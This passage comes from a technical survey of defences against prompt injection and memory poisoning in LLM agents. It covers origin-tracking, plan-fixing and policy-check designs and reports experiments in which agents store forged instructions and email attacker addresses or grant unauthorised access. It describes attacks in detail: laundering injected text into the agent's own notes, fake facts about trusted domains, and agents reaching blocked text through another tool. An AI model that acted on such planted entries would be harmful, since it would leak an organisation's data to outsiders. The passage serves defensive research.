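10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.104

Sharma therefore certifies that one false entry, whatever its wording, succeeds at most 10.4% of the time. The bound rises to 40.2% with two false entries and 68.4% with three. The proof assumes that the judge classifies the answers correctly. It also assumes that an attack must win a majority of runs, but the procedure picks the most common of three classes. With seven runs, three malicious answers could beat two correct ones and two that are neither.

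The sampling method suits facts better than rules. A draw of five entries from 20 leaves out any given entry three times in four, so the email rule would be missing from most runs. Santos-Grueiro's preflight test is designed to prevent this omission. Sharma's paper is an unreviewed preprint submitted to the IEEE.

### Values that a user has confirmed

*PerMIT*, also an unreviewed preprint, treats as trusted only what the user typed or confirmed on screen. It presents two theorems about the main model, which can read untrusted memory only after such a confirmation.

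Action Integrity covers the values in a sensitive tool call, such as the recipient of an email. In every possible run, each value is either exactly what the user typed or one the user confirmed, byte for byte, for that same tool. If the assistant tries to email an address from the supplier's contract, the employee sees the address, its source and her original request, and the email can't go out until she accepts.

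Reasoning Integrity is noninterference with one exception:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are two runs with the same starting state, user input and random choices, but their untrusted text may differ in any way. DT is the display transcript, a record of everything the system showed the user for confirmation and every decision the user made. Beh is the main model's sequence of memory operations, tool calls and replies. If the two runs have the same transcript, they have the same behaviour, so an attacker can influence the agent only through something that appears on the user's screen.

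*PerMIT* reports a check of the single-user core of both theorems in Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The proof files are available only on request until the paper is published. Such a check rules out mistakes in the reasoning but can't test the premises. The theorems assume that stored blocks never change, so they don't prove the integrity of the store. They also assume that the harness labels text correctly by source and that the screen shows each value accurately.

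The proofs don't cover the judgement of whoever confirms the values, whether that is the user, a checking model or both. If an employee accepts an address that differs from the real one by a single letter, it still counts as authorised under the theorem, because *PerMIT* defines trust as provenance and authorisation, not truth. Each acceptance covers one exact value for one tool, but has no limits on task, purpose or time. If the finance director confirms the outside accountant's address for an invoice in March, the assistant can use that address in a payroll message in June without asking again.

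### A note that keeps its origin

Confirmation protects nobody if the harness has lost track of which text needs it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, studies how this happens when an agent rewrites what it has read. Louck calls the process laundering and proposes a design in which a note's authority stays bound to its true origin. His example involves a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups:

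1. The agent reads the page while researching something else. The harness records the page's origin as untrusted because it came from the web, and gives it no authority to cause actions.
2. The agent saves a note in its own words, perhaps "Backup procedure: send the customer list to the archive address". Nothing in the wording looks like an attack, and a system that labelled notes by author would treat this one as the agent's own.
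3. In Louck's design, the note takes the lowest trust level among its sources. The web page is one of them, so the note has no authority either.
4. Weeks later, the user asks about backups. The agent retrieves the note and proposes to email the customer list.
5. The action check looks at the recipient's address and finds that an untrusted note supplied it. It then looks for two independent trusted sources that support the address, or for a fresh approval from the user. It finds neither and blocks the email.

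The approval in the last step is narrower than the one in *PerMIT*. It is a single-use token tied to the tool, the value, the amount and the time, so nobody can change the address after the user approves it.

Louck describes two other ways to launder text. A trusted tool may repeat an attacker's words in its output, or the attacker may plant several entries that seem to confirm one another. The design gives a tool's output the same trust level as the tool's least trusted input, and it never counts copies of untrusted text as independent sources.

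To prove that origin-bound authority works, Louck used a program that tries every possible sequence of events in a small model, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted sources. When the check relied on content, or on a record of derivation that rewriting can break, the search found a three-step attack (write, paraphrase, act). It also found an attack when the harness didn't record origins at the moment of writing. With origin-bound authority, none of the model's 3,270 reachable states broke the security rule. A search this small doesn't prove the same for an agent with thousands of notes. Louck argues, partly by machine and partly by hand, that size makes no difference, and leaves a fully mechanical proof to future work.

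All three theorems assume that the harness labels text correctly as it enters. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the harness will still label the tool's output as trusted. Louck suggests that requiring two sources limits the damage, but the published procedure applies this requirement only to values from untrusted items, so an address from a compromised trusted tool would pass without a second source.

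### Fixed plans and labelled data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, protects an agent's plan in much the same way as these systems protect its memory. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a model that works from the user's request writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the request to summarise a contract for a colleague, the plan might look like this:

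```
contract = find_document("supplier contract")
summary  = reader_model("Summarise this", contract)
address  = staff_directory("Anna")
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs these lines and makes the tool calls. A second model reads the contract and returns only a value, which the interpreter stores. The supplier's hidden instruction may spoil the summary, but it can't add a line to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the contract.

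A fixed plan can still go wrong through its data. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to send the summary to the contact person named in the contract. The plan would be legitimate, but the supplier would choose the address. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the call, its arguments and these records against a policy, then allows or denies the call. A policy could block sending anything to an address that came from an outside document.

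According to *PerMIT*, CaMeL's designers left formal verification to future work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible types and use of exceptions to direct a program make it hard to analyse a plan before it runs. *CaMeLoT*, a successor, adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan in advance.

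*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) lists CaMeL among the systems reported to stop nearly all attacks on benchmarks such as AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted injections. Task completion depends heavily on the kind of task. *PerMIT* cites AgentDyn, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, on which the tested versions of CaMeL completed none of the automated dynamic tasks. This fits CaMeL's design, because an agent that has to finish its plan before reading anything can't easily work through the checklist in Anna's email.

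FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the model go on planning as it works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the harness combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it:

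{Anna, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dan} = {Ben, Carla}

A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its context, because the harness can't detect which parts influenced the output. Ordinary code then enforces policies based on the labels. For example, the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it, and may send information only to people on that information's list of readers.

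Applied directly, these policies would stop the office assistant as soon as it read the supplier's contract, because its whole context would become untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the contract in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can call a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contract into another variable, and then send that summary to the colleague. A slightly finer policy allows this by requiring the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted, while letting the body of the message contain untrusted text. The tool choice and recipient meet this requirement because both come from the employee's request.

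When the planning model needs a fact about the contract, such as whether it includes a termination clause, it can send a yes-or-no question. The answer is untrusted but carries only one bit, and the operator may decide that the agent can safely act on it. How safe that is depends on the question, since a false "yes" to "Should we pay this invoice today?" could cause a wrong payment.

FIDES labels text by where it came from, not by its wording, so a cleverer instruction in the contract doesn't widen what the policies allow for a given call. Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled agent satisfies explicit secrecy, a property weaker than noninterference. It means that the publicly visible effects of any fixed sequence of steps don't depend on secret data, though the agent's choice of sequence still may. If the assistant sends a reminder only when the confidential plans mention a merger,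 anyone who sees the reminder learns something about the plans. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

In tests on AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack when suitable policies were in force. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every agent design tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables was not enough alone. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. A basic agent does poorly under such checks because everything it reads goes straight into its context. With the checks off, the extra machinery in FIDES reduced task completion by 6.3%.

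Neither system does much to stop a user from jailbreaking the model, because Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted, and CaMeL builds its plan from those messages.

### Rules that a task can't loosen

The email rule should hold for every task, but most permissions depend on what the user wants done. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of rule. The operator sets base rules once for the whole deployment, such as a ban on reading stored passwords or changing the agent's configuration. Before the agent uses any tool, a model drafts additional rules for the task from the user's request, and the user can edit them.

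The harness checks every tool call against the base rules first, and a denial at that stage is final. Zhao and colleagues state no theorem, but it follows that no set of task rules can permit what a base rule denies. For instance, even if a user approved task rules that allow access to the folder where a computer keeps its login keys, the agent still couldn't open it. With the email rule in the base set, a badly drafted task rule might let the assistant read too many files, but it couldn't let the assistant email the supplier.

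When a call matches no rule, the harness asks the user. Agents kept 87.4% of their usual task performance on average when every such request was refused, and 95.1% when users could approve up to three requests per task. Zhao and colleagues ran their security tests with all requests refused, so those results apply only to the setting with 87.4% performance. The tests did not measure what users would approve by mistake.

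In a large company, rules come from more than two places. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, define how to combine rules from the platform, the team, the user and the agent so that each addition can only narrow what is allowed. If the office assistant may use email, search and files, and it delegates work to an agent that may use search, files and the calendar, the delegated task gets only the tools on both lists:

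{email, search, files} ∩ {search, files, calendar} = {search, files}

Budgets and access to memory narrow in the same way, and any requirement for human approval carries over to the second agent. CapScope applies a similar principle to delegated permissions. The algebra guarantees that a combined policy is at least as strict as each of its parts, but not that the software will catch every violation. In an evaluation by Tripathi and colleagues, the system intervened on 94.8% of the events that violated policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

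### Valid tags and correct answers

A keyed tag shows that an authorised component wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true. Rahman and Kim, in a preprint that they say has not been peer reviewed, examine an attack that exploits this. A hijacked add-on with permission to write to memory adds a note such as "validation of this source is complete". The note has a valid tag and contains no instruction. The agent treats it as a record of its own work and skips the validation. In the office, a similar note could lead the assistant to act as if somebody had already confirmed a supplier's new bank details.

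Their remedy is a separate log of the safety steps that the agent has actually carried out. Only the code that performs actions can write to it, and each event has a tag that depends on the one before:

mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

Here a is the action, x the subject (such as a particular supplier) and s the step number. If the model proposes to skip a safety step, the harness searches the log for an event with the same action and subject. If it finds none, it carries out the safety step. Rewording the planted note doesn't affect this decision, because the harness never reads the note when making it.

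The log is better evidence than the note, but it records only that a step took place. As published, an event has no field for the outcome, so a failed check of bank details would count the same as a successful one. The lookup also does not check how long ago the step happened, although the supplier may have changed banks since. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that the method protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to it.

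An action check can similarly be misled by an incomplete or incorrect description of what it is judging. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at a Chinese security company, describes an action governed by two policies, one that permits it and one that forbids it. If other software passes only the first policy to the check, the check applies that policy correctly and returns "allow", even though the second policy forbids the action. The description of the action itself can also be incomplete. If the code that describes an email to the check leaves out the blind-copy field, the check can approve a message to a colleague that also goes to the supplier.

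Wang and colleagues propose an additional step between the check's answer and the action. This step confirms that the check used the current version of every required policy, and that the action about to run is the one the check examined. They tested parts of this proposal with two widely used policy engines in 72 scenarios. A later review found a flaw that these scenarios had missed. When the reviewer deleted the field identifying the target member from an otherwise valid payment request, both the main program and the researchers' reference program still accepted it. Wang and colleagues do not claim a machine-checked proof of safety.

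### A limit on obedience

None of these results guarantees that a model will follow a rule it has read. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions no such guarantee is possible. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some kind of behaviour, and treat the model as a mixture of two parts:

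P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₊ is the well-behaved part, and P₋ is the badly behaved part, whose average score is at most a negative number γ. The weight α is the bad part's share before any prompting, which training can make very small. The main assumption is that the two parts are distinguishable, meaning that each additional sentence of typical text from the bad part favours it over the good part by more than a fixed amount β on average, measured on a logarithmic scale.

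If α and β are both above zero, then for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt after which the model's expected score falls below γ + ε. In other words, the right prompt makes the whole model behave almost exactly like its bad part. The reason is ordinary probability. A model adapts its predictions to the text so far, and each sentence in the style of the bad part makes that part more likely to be the source. After n such sentences, the odds in favour of the bad part are roughly

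α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

If α is one in a million and β is 1, fourteen sentences are enough to bring the odds to about even. If training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only about seven more sentences. These values are only illustrative, but they show why making bad behaviour rare is much less secure than making it impossible.

The result applies even if nobody can edit the model's rules, because the attacker in the theorem only adds text and never changes what came before. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version for a fixed protective prompt that comes before the attacker's text, where the email rule sits in the context. This version needs stronger assumptions. The model's two parts must remain distinguishable after any opening text that ends in a badly behaved sentence, and the evidence from successive sentences must not vary too much. The protective prompt then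 lowers the starting odds by a finite amount, which the attacker can make up with a longer text. Limiting the length of each message doesn't solve the problem, because another version covers attacks spread over a conversation.

A real system could still escape if the required text didn't fit in the context window or the harness ended the conversation first. A real model may also not divide so neatly into two parts. For example, if both parts made the same predictions about text inside tool results, the supplier's contract couldn't shift the balance between them. Developers try to approach that condition by training models to give tool results less authority, but experiments by Ye and colleagues on role markers suggest that current models are some way from it.

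The theorem is about what the model outputs, and an action check runs after that output. A long enough prompt might make the assistant propose the forbidden email nearly every time, but a correct check would still block each one.

### Actions and speech

The action check can do this because code can decide exactly whether an email breaks the rule. It reads the recipient's address from a known field and checks whether the domain is on the company's list. No field shows whether a reply breaks a rule such as "never disparage a competitor". The assistant could break that rule with irony, in another language, or by answering "yes" to a disparaging question. An operator can have a second model read each reply before it is sent, but that model will also make mistakes, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past both models.

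Most of the designs therefore concentrate on actions. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default, and Louck's guarantee doesn't cover biased answers. Zhao and colleagues describe six attacks that show the effect of this focus, all of which got past ClawGuard through add-ons with hidden instructions. One told the agent to give websites about green energy a high score without reviewing them, and another told it to remove paragraphs mentioning topics such as climate or diversity from a document. Neither required a suspicious tool call, because the agent's assigned tasks were already to score websites and edit documents.

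Some rules about what an assistant may say become enforceable if the operator restates them as rules about where information comes from. It is difficult to recognise a confidential plan by its wording, but with reader labels like those in FIDES, the harness can stop the assistant from sending outsiders anything derived from the folder that contains the plans, including translations and paraphrases. The restated rule is broader, since it would also block a harmless message giving the date of the next planning meeting if the assistant had found the date in that folder. A rule against giving legal advice can't be restated this way because the assistant's legal knowledge comes from its training, which leaves no document to label. The operator has to rely on the model to follow that rule.

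## Experiments on planting false entries in trusted memory

The email rule depends on which domains belong to the company. If the assistant keeps that information in its ordinary memory, an attacker can defeat the rule without changing it. Suppose the supplier sends a document that presents the supplier's domain as one of the company's, and the assistant saves this as a fact about its employer. Weeks later, an employee asks it to send internal correspondence to everyone on a project, including someone with an address at that domain. The assistant follows the unchanged rule, and the correspondence goes to the supplier.

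An action check with its own protected domain list would stop this message, but an employer can't easily protect every such fact. For example, a rule to discuss salaries only with the HR team depends on who is in that team, which an assistant may learn from emails.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* distinguishes four ways that temporary input can enter an agent's lasting memory. The agent may obey an instruction in the text to remember something. It may save material because its system prompt tells it to keep whatever seems useful. It may condense a session into lasting notes when the context fills up or the session ends. It may also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases the model decides what to keep, so the planted text doesn't need to contain an instruction. In later sessions, the agent retrieves the entry as its own knowledge, usually with no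 record of its source. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which a web agent read one manipulated product page and saved the injected instructions. It later recalled them on other websites, which bypassed its permission checks.

### AgentPoison, MINJA and attackers with less access

AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) assumes an attacker who can write directly to the agent's memory or document store. The attacker adds entries that the agent retrieves when a request contains a particular trigger phrase, so the agent behaves normally otherwise. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, gives the attack's success rate as at least 80% with under 0.1% of entries poisoned. Restricting who can write to the store, or tagging entries with a secret key, would stop this attacker.

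In MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025), the attacker needs no write access and only sends queries to the agent, which then saves the malicious records itself. Singh gives the attack's success rate as 76.8%. A keyed tag wouldn't help against it, because the agent has permission to write.

An outsider who can only supply a document or web page has less access than either of these attackers. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tests this case with 3,240 attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker could not see the memory, send messages as the user or find out which model was in use. For each type of attack, the researchers measured how often the agent stored the planted entry and how often a stored entry affected a later session.

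| Type of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored entries that took effect | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored entries that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Instruction that waits for a common reply from the user | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition that makes a claim seem important | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact presented as ordinary knowledge | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
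| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type and averaging the results gives a success rate for the complete attack of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. For the false fact, the type closest to the supplier's claim about its domain, the rates are about 0.5% and 27%. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes saves memories more freely and puts them into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks up a memory only when the model calls a search tool.

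These conditions are more realistic than direct write access, but they are still simulated. In the email, Slack and web tasks, the agent received the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted external data, not through its usual tools. Results may differ with other models.

The researchers also tried four existing detectors of prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as an explicit command, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 62%. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, raised its detection rate from 38% to 48%, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5%.

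For this reason the paper recommends defences on the write path, which act after the agent decides to save something but before it does so. These include narrower rules about what the agent may store, records of each entry's origin, and summaries that keep trusted and untrusted text separate. The paper also proposes checking saved entries before the agent uses them. The researchers tested none of these defences. OpenClaw's lower storage rates support the case for narrower rules, although the two agents also differ in other ways.

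### Six defences against a stored instruction

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) compared defences placed at four points between a planted document and a harmful action. The planted document was a forged compliance document requiring copies of outgoing email to go to an outside address. Each attack run had four sessions. Between sessions, the harness erased the conversation but kept the agent's memory. In the first session, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules in the document store and save them. The next two sessions were unrelated, and in the fourth the user asked the agent to draft a project status email. The attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address, or sent the contents of a confidential project document to any other unauthorised recipient.

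Leong ran nine open-weight models without a defence and with each of six defences. Each combination had 40 runs with the attack and 40 without:

9 models × 7 conditions × 2 × 40 runs = 5,040 runs

All the email and memory tools were simulations.

| Layer | Defence | How it works | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models with reproducible baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No defence | | 88.6% | 99.6% |
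| Input | Minimiser | Removes irrelevant parts of the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Input | Sanitiser | Searches the user's request for signs of injection | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieval | RAG Sanitiser | Applies the same search to retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieval | RAG LLM Judge | Has a small model judge each retrieved document | 88.9% | 100% |
| Instruction | Prompt Hardening | Adds four security rules to the system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
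| Tool | Memory Sandbox | Removes the tool that reads saved entries | 11.1% | 0% |

The two input filters could not have worked because they examined only the user's harmless request, not the document. The two retrieval filters examined the document but never flagged it in 360 runs each. Their detectors were weak: one was built from 60 examples, and the other was a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the forged document in all 50 trials, with no false alarms on ten harmless documents. These results are promising, but the test used only one forged document, and Leong did not run these models as judges inside an agent.

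Prompt Hardening is the closest of the six to a protected rule without an action check. Its rules prohibited the model from sending email to any address the user had not supplied in the current session. Seven models sent the emails anyway. The lower average comes entirely from one model, whose undefended result Leong could not later reproduce.

Memory Sandbox, which lets the agent list the names of its saved entries but not read them, worked on eight of the nine models. The ninth found the forged document again in the document store and followed it. That result did not reproduce, but three other models, hosted on Amazon's Bedrock service, got around the sandbox in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs. When Leong removed GPT-5.1's reading tool in the last session, the attack still succeeded in 74 of 99 runs. When Leong also removed document search, it failed in all 905 runs across GPT-5.1 and the smaller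 GPT-4.1-mini. A defence therefore has to block every way the agent can reach the same text. Leong didn't measure how much an assistant loses when it can't read its own memory, but the loss would be considerable in an office.

A less drastic alternative kept the reading tool but removed forwarding instructions and any address that wasn't in the user's current message. It cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on three models. It does not clean documents that the agent opens again, and Leong expects that an attacker could get past it by disguising an address.

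Leong chose the nine models because they were vulnerable, and six belong to the Qwen family. Nearly every combination gave the same result in all 40 runs, so the thousands of trials are not independent, and the evidence amounts to nine models tested on one attack. None of the six defences checked an email's recipient against a fixed list. The domain check for the email rule would have blocked these messages, because the attacker's address was outside the organisation.

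### Storing an instruction and acting on it

Leong's title refers to the difference between storing an injected instruction and acting on it later. The nine open-weight models stored the instruction in every attack run, so Leong could use them to study only the second step. To study both steps, Leong tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without defences, with ten runs for most models and 40 for four. Seven models sent email to the attacker in at least 90% of runs, and eleven others did so in some runs.

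Three of the other models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, saved the attacker's address in 40, 33 and 31 of 40 runs respectively. They never sent anything to it, but they sent almost no email at all, because the user had asked only for a draft and supplied no content. When Leong gave them the content and asked them to send the message, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in five and Claude Haiku 4.5 in six.

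The wording of the saved entry seems to affect whether a model emails the attacker. In that follow-up, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent email to the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where they had saved a plain forwarding instruction. They sent none in the other 23 runs, where they had saved a warning, a note to verify the instruction first, or nothing containing the address. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 saved the address in a few runs, always inside a security warning.

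A dormant entry can therefore become dangerous when the task changes, and perhaps also when the model changes. GPT-5 sent email to the attacker in one of ten runs, and its successor, GPT-5.1, did so in all ten. An operator who upgraded the model but kept the memory might activate an instruction that the old model had ignored, although Leong did not test transferring memory between models.

Faults in the test can also make a model look safe. An early trial of 21 models found no successful attacks in 210 runs because the forged document wasn't in the document store. A later bug saved only the name of each entry, not its contents. GPT-5.1 never sent the email when that bug was present, but sent it every time without the bug.

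### Authority collapse

An entry can be true and still cause harm if the agent treats it as permission. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, study what happens when an agent merges its conversations and tool results into short lasting memories. A sentence in a third party's report and a statement by the user may both become the same entry about the user. Only the user's own statement should allow the agent to change the user's profile, but the entry no longer shows which it was. They call this authority collapse. It produces a false upgrade when

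uses implied by the stored entry ⊄ uses permitted by its source

where ⊄ means that at least one use on the left is missing on the right.

To measure false upgrades, Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of histories from airline, retail and telecom tasks. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one it came from the user and in the other from a source that could not authorise the later action. They ran the pairs through 49 combinations of seven memory-writing methods and seven models. False upgrades occurred in 48 of them. The exception, which paired GPT-5.5 with a method based on the memory product Mem0, stored none of the unauthorised claims.

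The figure of 48 in 49 counts any combination with at least one upgrade. On average, the agents gave too much authority to 17.8% of the unauthorised claims, ranging from 5.2% with GPT-5.5 to 30.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not store most of the rest, but they upgraded about two thirds of the claims they did store. When the researchers forced the models to store the claim, the upgrade rate rose to 55.8%. It fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to record the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim.

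In a separate test, models received entries that no longer showed their source and took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time. Zhan and colleagues then tested labels in a complete system. A model identified the message that best supported each entry, and fixed code turned that message's source into a label that stayed with the entry. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. The researchers had chosen the action model that responded best to correct labels in earlier tests, so other models may do worse.

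Merging memory entries can remove signs of doubt about a claim as well as its source. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave the memory products mem0 and LangMem a tentative remark that a member of staff had become an administrator. Both rewrote it as a plain fact in every test, whereas a store that kept the original words never did. Five models then decided whether to grant her requests for access. Given the plain version, they granted every request that the false administrator status would permit. Attributing the claim to a user made little difference to four of the five, and adding a forged official source made none. Tentative phrases such as "probably" or "rumor has it" cut the rate of false approvals from 81% to between 0 and 40%, depending on the model, but most of the models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement.

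Outdated memory entries caused the same failure without an attacker. When a user really had been an administrator but lost the role in a session the agent never saw, the old entry stayed in memory as a current fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem, though each figure is based on only 16 requests.

Warnings attached to the memory worked poorly. With an "unverified" tag, the models still wrongly granted 28 to 52% of requests based on the planted mem0 entry. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but the models referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. Leong similarly found that marking a recalled entry as unvalidated had no effect on GPT-5.1 or GPT-4.1-mini. Labels are safer when code enforces them, as in the designs by Louck and by Costa and colleagues, than when they depend on a model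 to heed them.

Kwon found that a second source worked much better. When the agent could also consult a staff directory, three models made no wrong approvals and referred no requests unnecessarily. The experiment kept the directory correct, so the result depends on the directory being harder to poison than the memory. In the office, a domain list in the protected tier could serve the same purpose.

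### Trust based on wording or on origin

Singh tested a memory that weighs conflicting statements by their reliability instead of keeping the newest. One version estimates reliability from wording, so "I think" lowers it and "confirmed" raises it. This works well when people sound sure only of things they know. In four groups of invented conversations, this version found the current fact every time, while keeping the newest statement did so 67% of the time. It was always wrong in a fifth group, where the false statements sounded confident and the true one hesitant.

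An attacker can choose to sound confident. Singh's estimator gave confidently worded false entries an average reliability of 0.96 and hesitant ones 0.25. He therefore proposes a limit based on origin:

r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

Confident wording can't raise r above the trust assigned to the source. When only two values are possible, each report multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r). For a web page with trust 0.2, that is

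0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

so each additional false report from the web makes the false value less likely. At 0.5 a report has no effect, and above 0.5 enough repetition can win. (With more than two possible values, the same method gives a lower threshold.)

In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact and up to 50 false ones contradicted it. The memory with the origin limit never changed its answer in 400 trials of each setting. Judging by wording alone or keeping the newest report failed after a single false report. Following the majority of reports worked against three false reports but failed against ten.

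This protection disappeared when the false reports passed through a trusted tool and took on its trust level. Giving the reports the trust level of their original source restored the protection. Singh simulated this fix but didn't build the tracking a real system would need to apply it. He also assigned the trust levels by hand, and the largest experiments were artificial.

The origin limit also blocks true corrections from low-trust sources. When Singh sent correct updates through a channel with trust 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%, and to 21% where there was the most conflicting information. In the office, if a partner firm emailed to say it had changed its address, the assistant would keep using the old one until somebody inside the company confirmed the change.

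### The cost when nobody is attacking

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the side effects of four defences on ordinary conversations with no planted text. The test used five long conversations, cut to 150 turns each, and 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran each condition three times with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Defence | Legitimate material blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
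| Search for known injection phrases | None | 0% |
| Check of each turn's origin | None | 0% |
| Model screens each turn before saving | 0.4% of turns | 1.5% |
| Model screens each memory before use | 2.2% of memories judged | 3.0% |
| All four together | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of memories | 4.5% |

Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any defence, but the test could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points from screening memories before use, but about two thirds of that loss came from comparing two different answering models.

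Accuracy doesn't measure all the harm done by screening memories before use. The screen withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, only two gave any reason for suspicion and 26 were relevant to the question, although withholding those 26 changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only three cases. The screening model saw each memory without the question or the original conversation, which may explain why it wrongly withheld many of them.

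The zero for the origin check is a poor guide to its drawbacks in practice, because the conversations carried no information about origin. The check treated every turn as the user's own and had nothing to block. An office assistant reads outside email all day, so the drop in accuracy that Singh measured for genuine corrections is a better guide to the drawbacks an origin check might have there.

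## Experiments on rules lost when the context is shortened

When a long session fills the context window, the harness compacts the context, and the text it replaces may include a rule that the user gave in conversation or that the agent loaded from a policy document. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents then break the rule. One of the rules Chen tested, which forbids sending email to anyone outside the company's domain, is almost the same as the office assistant's rule.

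Each test session began with a rule and continued with a long stretch of harmless work. It ended with a request for something the rule forbade. The request included everything the agent needed to carry it out, so the agent had no practical reason to refuse. Ordinary code then read the agent's tool call and decided whether it broke the rule, for example by looking at the recipient's domain. Chen ran nine rules on seven models under seven conditions, three times each:

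9 × 7 × 7 × 3 = 1,323 episodes

No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so compaction removed much of the rule's effect but not all of it. Chen notes that DeepSeek did worse after compaction (16 of 27 episodes) than with no rule at all (10 of 27), and suggests that a summary which describes the pending task but omits the rule makes the task look normal. With so few episodes, the difference could be chance.

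A separate model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary had lost it and in none of the 90 where the summary had kept it. These episodes cover five of the models and include some with an attack. A smaller test on GLM-5.1 gives better evidence that losing the rule caused the violations. GLM broke the rule in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted it, and in none with the same summary and the rule put back. It also obeyed the rule in an uncompacted session of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not cause the violations, although real sessions are much longer.

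Compaction mostly increased violations of rules that a company makes up for itself. Violations rose by an average of 50 percentage points across five such rules, including a rise of 62 points for the email rule. The average rise was only 6 points for four rules that resemble those developers already train models to follow, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A model that has lost one of these four rules may still refuse because of its training, but it doesn't learn in training which domains belong to the office assistant's employer.

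### Who writes the summary and where the rule is

One model can write the summary and a different one can act on it. Chen tested every combination of three models in the two roles, using the five company-specific rules and 15 runs per combination. The figures are the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
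| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

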